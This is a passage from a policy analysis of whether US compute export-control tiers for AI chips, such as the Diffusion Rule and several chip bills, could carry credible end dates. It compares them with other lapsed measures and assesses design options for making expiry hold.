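| US Export Administration Act | Congress | Act of Congress | Security agencies | IEEPA | US courts, which accepted IEEPA | Replaced in every long gap |
| US national emergencies | President | One signature | Sanctions officials | A new emergency | US courts, rarely | Just under half of about 90 had ended by mid-2025 |
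| US assault weapons ban | Congress | Act of Congress | Gun control supporters | State bans only | US courts | Lapsed |
| Section 702 surveillance | Congress | Act of Congress | Intelligence agencies | Existing court orders | US courts | Expired in June 2026; collection continues |
| Wassenaar encryption limit | 33 governments | Unanimity | Intelligence agencies | National export rules | Nobody | Lapsed; US kept its own limit until 2002 |
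| US control on AI image software | Commerce | One official's finding, after three years | Security agencies | Permanent control list | US courts, in part | One-year term lasted at least three |

In the clearest lapses, someone who wanted the measure gone could block its renewal, and its supporters had no substitute ready. Both were true of the assault weapons ban and of the UN's Mali sanctions, whose renewal Russia vetoed. Where supporters had a substitute, they generally used it, as the EU did for steel. The voting rule matters less on its own, since even a unanimity requirement has not ended the EU's economic sanctions on Russia. Thirteen mostly prominent cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a country in a restricted tier should check whether an opponent of the tier could block its renewal and whether its supporters have a substitute ready.

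### A tier set by US regulation

The Commerce Department could renew a tier by publishing a notice, without a vote in Congress. The other departments it consults answer to the same president.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had this weak kind of end date. Its chip allowances for middle-tier countries covered 2025 to 2027, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presented them as a "three-year roadmap" that would make planning easier for industry. But BIS set no figures for later years. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, four departments would review later allowances each year, and Commerce would deny applications once a country had used up its allowance. If the departments had not agreed on a figure for 2028, a country could have been left with a licence requirement and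 no new allowance.

Commerce could also let a tier expire and write a similar rule the next day under the 2018 export control law. The Diffusion Rule also cited IEEPA, so a president might be able to rely on that statute even if Congress narrowed the 2018 law.

Nobody outside the US government could do much about a renewal. No treaty obliges the United States to sell chips, WTO rules contain an exception for security measures, and the 2018 law exempts Commerce's export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A judge might refuse to punish an exporter for breaking an expired rule, but would be very unlikely to stop Commerce from renewing the rule the day before it expired.

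A middle-tier country would therefore have little reason to rely on an end date in a US regulation unless the president in office on that date wanted the tier to end. The next presidential election would be a better guide to whether the tier would last, as the fate of the Diffusion Rule showed.

### End dates in the chip bills

Congress could set the date itself, which would be more credible because Commerce can't amend a statute. The closest of the few proposals to do so is the *RESTRICT Act* (2025), which Representative Gregory Meeks introduced that December. It would create two classes of country. Exports of advanced chips to a broad group would need a licence, and Commerce would have to refuse every licence for buyers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. American companies that met security standards could send chips to their own data centres in the broad group without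 a licence. All these provisions would expire five years after enactment.

The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) has a three-year term, during which each export of advanced chips to China would need both approval from Commerce and a joint resolution of Congress.

But the chips would still be restricted after either end date, because Commerce's existing licence requirements have a separate legal basis and would outlast the new law. Expiry would only restore Commerce's discretion. That could still matter to a Chinese buyer, since Commerce has considered applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case since January 2026. A Malaysian company would still need whatever licence Commerce required.

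According to the records of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), neither bill has moved past its introduction. AIP's *RESTRICT Act of 2025* (2025) lists 15 co-sponsors, and AIP's *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) lists five, all of them Democrats.

Two Senate bills with sponsors from both parties have no general end date. The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would ban exports of advanced chips to foreign adversaries permanently and freeze the definition of an advanced chip for 30 months. After that, the Commerce Department could change the definition only with a majority vote of an interagency committee and a briefing to Congress. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) includes a "temporary prohibition" on licences for China and other countries of concern. The prohibition would end 14 days after the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, but the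 bill sets no deadline for this, so the secretary could prolong the prohibition by not finishing the strategy. The bill's ban on the most powerful chips is permanent.

The public comments on the Diffusion Rule were another chance to propose an end date. The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 67 comments by mid-May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association attacked the tiers and the caps in its comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). An industry that wants a rule withdrawn has little reason to propose an end date that would make the rule easier to accept.

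With so few proposals and no trial of one, any assessment of an end date on compute tiers is mostly inference from other fields.

### Tiers agreed among several countries

Suppose the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which supply most of the advanced chips and the machines that make them, agreed on a common list of compute tiers. The list would expire after five years unless all five renewed it. This end date would be much more credible than one in a US regulation, because any of the five governments could end the list by refusing to renew it, and its exporters would press it to do so.

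However, each government would still have its own export law. The United States could keep its controls even if other members ended theirs. Because US controls cover chips made abroad with US technology, a chip made in Taiwan could still need a US licence after the common list lapsed. The end date would mean much more if each member also promised to end its national controls on the same countries.

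The restricted countries would have no right to enforce an agreement they hadn't joined. A tier agreement could include countries like Malaysia, as the textile treaty included exporters, and place obligations on both sides.

The timing of those obligations matters too, since China lost most of its leverage by opening its markets first. Malaysia could keep its leverage by giving foreign inspectors access to its data centres one year at a time and letting that access expire if the supplier countries broke their promise.

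None of this is likely to work for China. The United States wants to slow China's progress in AI, and that aim has no natural end date. Neither country would have reason to trust an end date on the lowest tier without a broader settlement between them.

### Who would fight over renewal

Compute tiers should be easier to end than antidumping duties, because domestic companies that benefit from a duty ask to keep it, while chip controls reduce sales for some of the most valuable companies in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that country caps would have a "perverse effect", pushing buyers towards foreign chips even when those were worse. *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar case against further restrictions. The industry's protests helped to bring down the Diffusion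 Rule, and an end date would give this already powerful lobby another opportunity to oppose the tiers.

Other American companies would gain from renewal, though, because AI developers and cloud companies compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Representative John Moolenaar proposed, would require a chipmaker to offer its chips to American buyers for at least 15 days before selling them to China or another country of concern. The chipmaker also could not make those foreign sales while it had a backlog of American orders. Companies that used this right to buy first would have good reason to defend it.

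Exemptions can also divide the opposition to a restriction. An American cloud company that can take chips to Malaysia without the licence its local competitors need may well prefer to keep the restriction. Chipmakers would still oppose it, but less strongly during a shortage, when they can sell the same chips to buyers in the United States.

Security groups would be the most dependable defenders of the tiers. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for tighter chip controls, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. Both sides can use evidence of smuggling, since it shows that the controls are being evaded and gives officials a reason to tighten them. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as having expanded progressively, if unevenly, since 2022.

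The countries in the restricted tiers would gain the most from a lapse but have no vote on renewal. They can offer investment or threaten to buy elsewhere, though these tactics work better for rich countries than for poor ones.

### The case for an end date

Limits on computing power go out of date very quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, over a five-year term it would grow by a factor of

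**2.5⁵ ≈ 98**,

or about 100-fold. A country allowance equal to 1% of one quarter's new capacity at the start would equal only about 0.01% at the end. A middle tier meant to be moderately restrictive would have become close to a ban, without anyone deciding that it should.

Growth may well not continue at this pace for five more years. It has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, although it isn't statistically significant. But even at 1.5-fold growth a year, quarterly capacity would be nearly eight times as large by the end of the term.

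The Diffusion Rule's allowances were small from the start. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2025 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 300,000 H100 chips, six times the rule's basic allowance for a middle-tier country through 2027. The record for computing power in a single AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

A fixed limit can also become too loose. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Someone worried about what a restricted buyer could do with its computing power would want the limit to fall.

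These figures are a strong reason to revise the limits often. They are a weaker reason to give the tiers an end date, because Commerce could renew a tier with the same numbers, and five years is too long to wait for a correction. Tying each country's allowance to world chip sales and updating it every year would address the shrinking share more directly.

An end date would also force Commerce to justify each country's tier again. The chip industry called it inexplicable that the Diffusion Rule left more than 20 NATO allies, including Poland and the Czech Republic, out of the top tier. (The rule's own list implies 19.) Commerce would have to explain why Poland should stay out of the top tier, rather than wait for Poland to persuade it to reopen the matter, as it could under a permanent rule. However, a single paragraph about the risk of smuggling might be enough of an explanation.

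The third argument is that restricted countries would have more reason to cooperate if they could see a way out of the restrictions. The Diffusion Rule offered them only a doubled allowance within the middle tier. To get it, a government had to align its export controls, energy policy and technology security with the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* criticises the rule for giving friendly countries no clear path to the top tier.

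But cooperation pays only if it changes the outcome, which is an argument for stated conditions more than for a plain end date.

### The case against

A country that expects a restriction to end may refuse to bargain in the meantime. After the Diffusion Rule collapsed, the United Arab Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027, according to ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. Its basic allowance under the rule was about 50,000 for the whole period. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because chips for approved American operators would not have counted towards the allowance. Still, a government that had rushed to sign a security agreement to double its allowance would have accepted conditions for an increase it soon didn't need.

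A country that waits five years without modern chips may lose engineers and investors it can't easily win back, so only a near or very believable end date is likely to make many governments wait.

Stockpiling is a bigger risk if buyers expect the United States to restore a restriction after it lapses. They would order as many chips as they could during the gap, and some would probably resell them. Chips lose value as newer ones appear, which limits the damage, but a large stock could still be used to train or run dangerous systems for years.

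Security risks may also grow during the term. The growth in computing power that makes an allowance look too small also means that a lapse in five years would release far more of it than a lapse today, and nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do with it. If the end date were in a statute, the tier might expire only because Congress was fighting about something else, as Section 702 did in 2026. Commerce could quickly replace most of the controls under its own authority, but the end date would then achieve very little.

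These objections are strongest for China and weakest for countries like Poland, where a mistaken lapse would do limited harm and the United States has many other ways to work with the government. An end date therefore makes most sense for the middle tier. If every tier had the same end date, the idea would probably fail, because no president would want to be seen letting controls on China expire.

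### Designs that could make the date hold

Suppose Commerce lets one in five tiers expire and replaces half of those, so that one in ten ends without a replacement. A fixed cap would make every tier expire on time, but if Commerce then replaced four out of five, only one in five would end without a replacement. Making renewal harder therefore achieves much less than it seems to, unless the design also deals with replacement.

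Requiring joint consent for renewal has the best record of ending measures outright, as with the UN's Mali sanctions and the encryption limit. For chips, the consent would have to come from governments or chambers that can disagree with each other. Signatures from Commerce, State and Defense would add little, because one president can direct all three. Governments could still get around a veto by agreeing on a much longer term while all of them were willing, as the EU did with its Russian list, or one government could keep the measure in force under its own law.

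A burden of proof that rises at each renewal would suit a technology whose risks become clearer with time. Commerce might renew a tier once on its own finding, a second time only with published evidence of diversion, and a third time only if Congress voted for it. The conditions for extending a safeguard offer some support for this approach, and the Archbridge Institute's summary of research on US state sunset laws also recommends affirmative votes and more demanding procedures for renewal. However, the decision has to pass to a different body. In the US control on AI image software, it only moved up to a more senior official in the same department. Commerce could also classify its evidence, or issue a slightly different rule and start again at the first step.

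A fixed time limit can end a measure when the stakes are modest, as it did with the US safeguard on washing machines. But a determined government can get around the limit, as the EU did with its steel measure, and governments care about AI chips at least as much as they care about steel.

A ban on equivalent replacements would close that loophole, at least on paper. The Agreement on Safeguards contains such bans, and governments turned to measures the bans didn't cover. Governments could do the same with chip rules in many ways, by restricting the chip, the data centre, the cloud service or the owner. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that Commerce was preparing a new system of controls while denying that it would bring back the Diffusion Rule. A useful ban would have to cover any rule that stopped the same buyers from getting similar computing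 power, and let a court decide what counted as similar. Only a statute or treaty could do that, and Congress could repeal the statute.

Compensation, which the safeguards agreement also uses, would let the United States renew a tier but require it to give the affected countries something in return, so it would have some reason to let a marginal tier expire. The United States could promise each country guaranteed access to American cloud computing, or a larger allowance of older chips, for every year a tier continued past its end date. It could cheat by offering chips nobody wanted or cloud services it could switch off. Few middle-tier countries could retaliate effectively, although Malaysia has some leverage because its factories package and test a large share of the world's chips.

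In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that independent reviewers examine economically significant US regulations at regular intervals. He prefers to give this job to each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, rather than to Congress's auditors, the White House's regulatory office, the agencies themselves or a new agency. If the inspector general found that a rule's costs exceeded its benefits, the agency would have to rescind it, change it or justify it again with a new analysis. He suggests starting with a pilot study.

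Such a review could expose a compute tier whose allowance had become absurdly small. Reviews by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission often change agencies without abolishing them, which supports that modest hope. But a review would be a weak way to end a tier, because the tier wouldn't expire by default and Commerce could answer a bad review with a new justification. Chip controls are also hard to assess with cost-benefit analysis. Lost sales are easy to count, but much of the benefit is military or criminal use that never happens, and officials may keep the evidence for it secret.

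The review might not happen on time either. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* finds that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow, partly because the institutions doing the reviews did not suit the reviews' goals. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, argues in *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* that reviews without an expiry date "often lack teeth". Reviewers' independence is another problem, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

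Automatic promotion looks more promising for countries that the United States wants to win over. A country would move to a better tier, without a vote, once it met published criteria such as passing an export control law, licensing its large data centres and accounting for every advanced chip it had imported. The UN's arms restrictions on Iran give some support for this approach, because they expired in 2020 despite American opposition.

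The credibility of an end date depends largely on who decides whether a country has met the criteria. China could have escaped the special price rules by qualifying as a market economy, but each importing country judged that under its own law. If Commerce could decide for itself whether Malaysia's controls were "adequate", it could refuse promotion indefinitely. An outside auditor and numerical criteria would make that harder. Commerce could still change the criteria just before a country met them, unless Congress had written them into law, which would also give a Malaysian data centre company something definite to show its bank.
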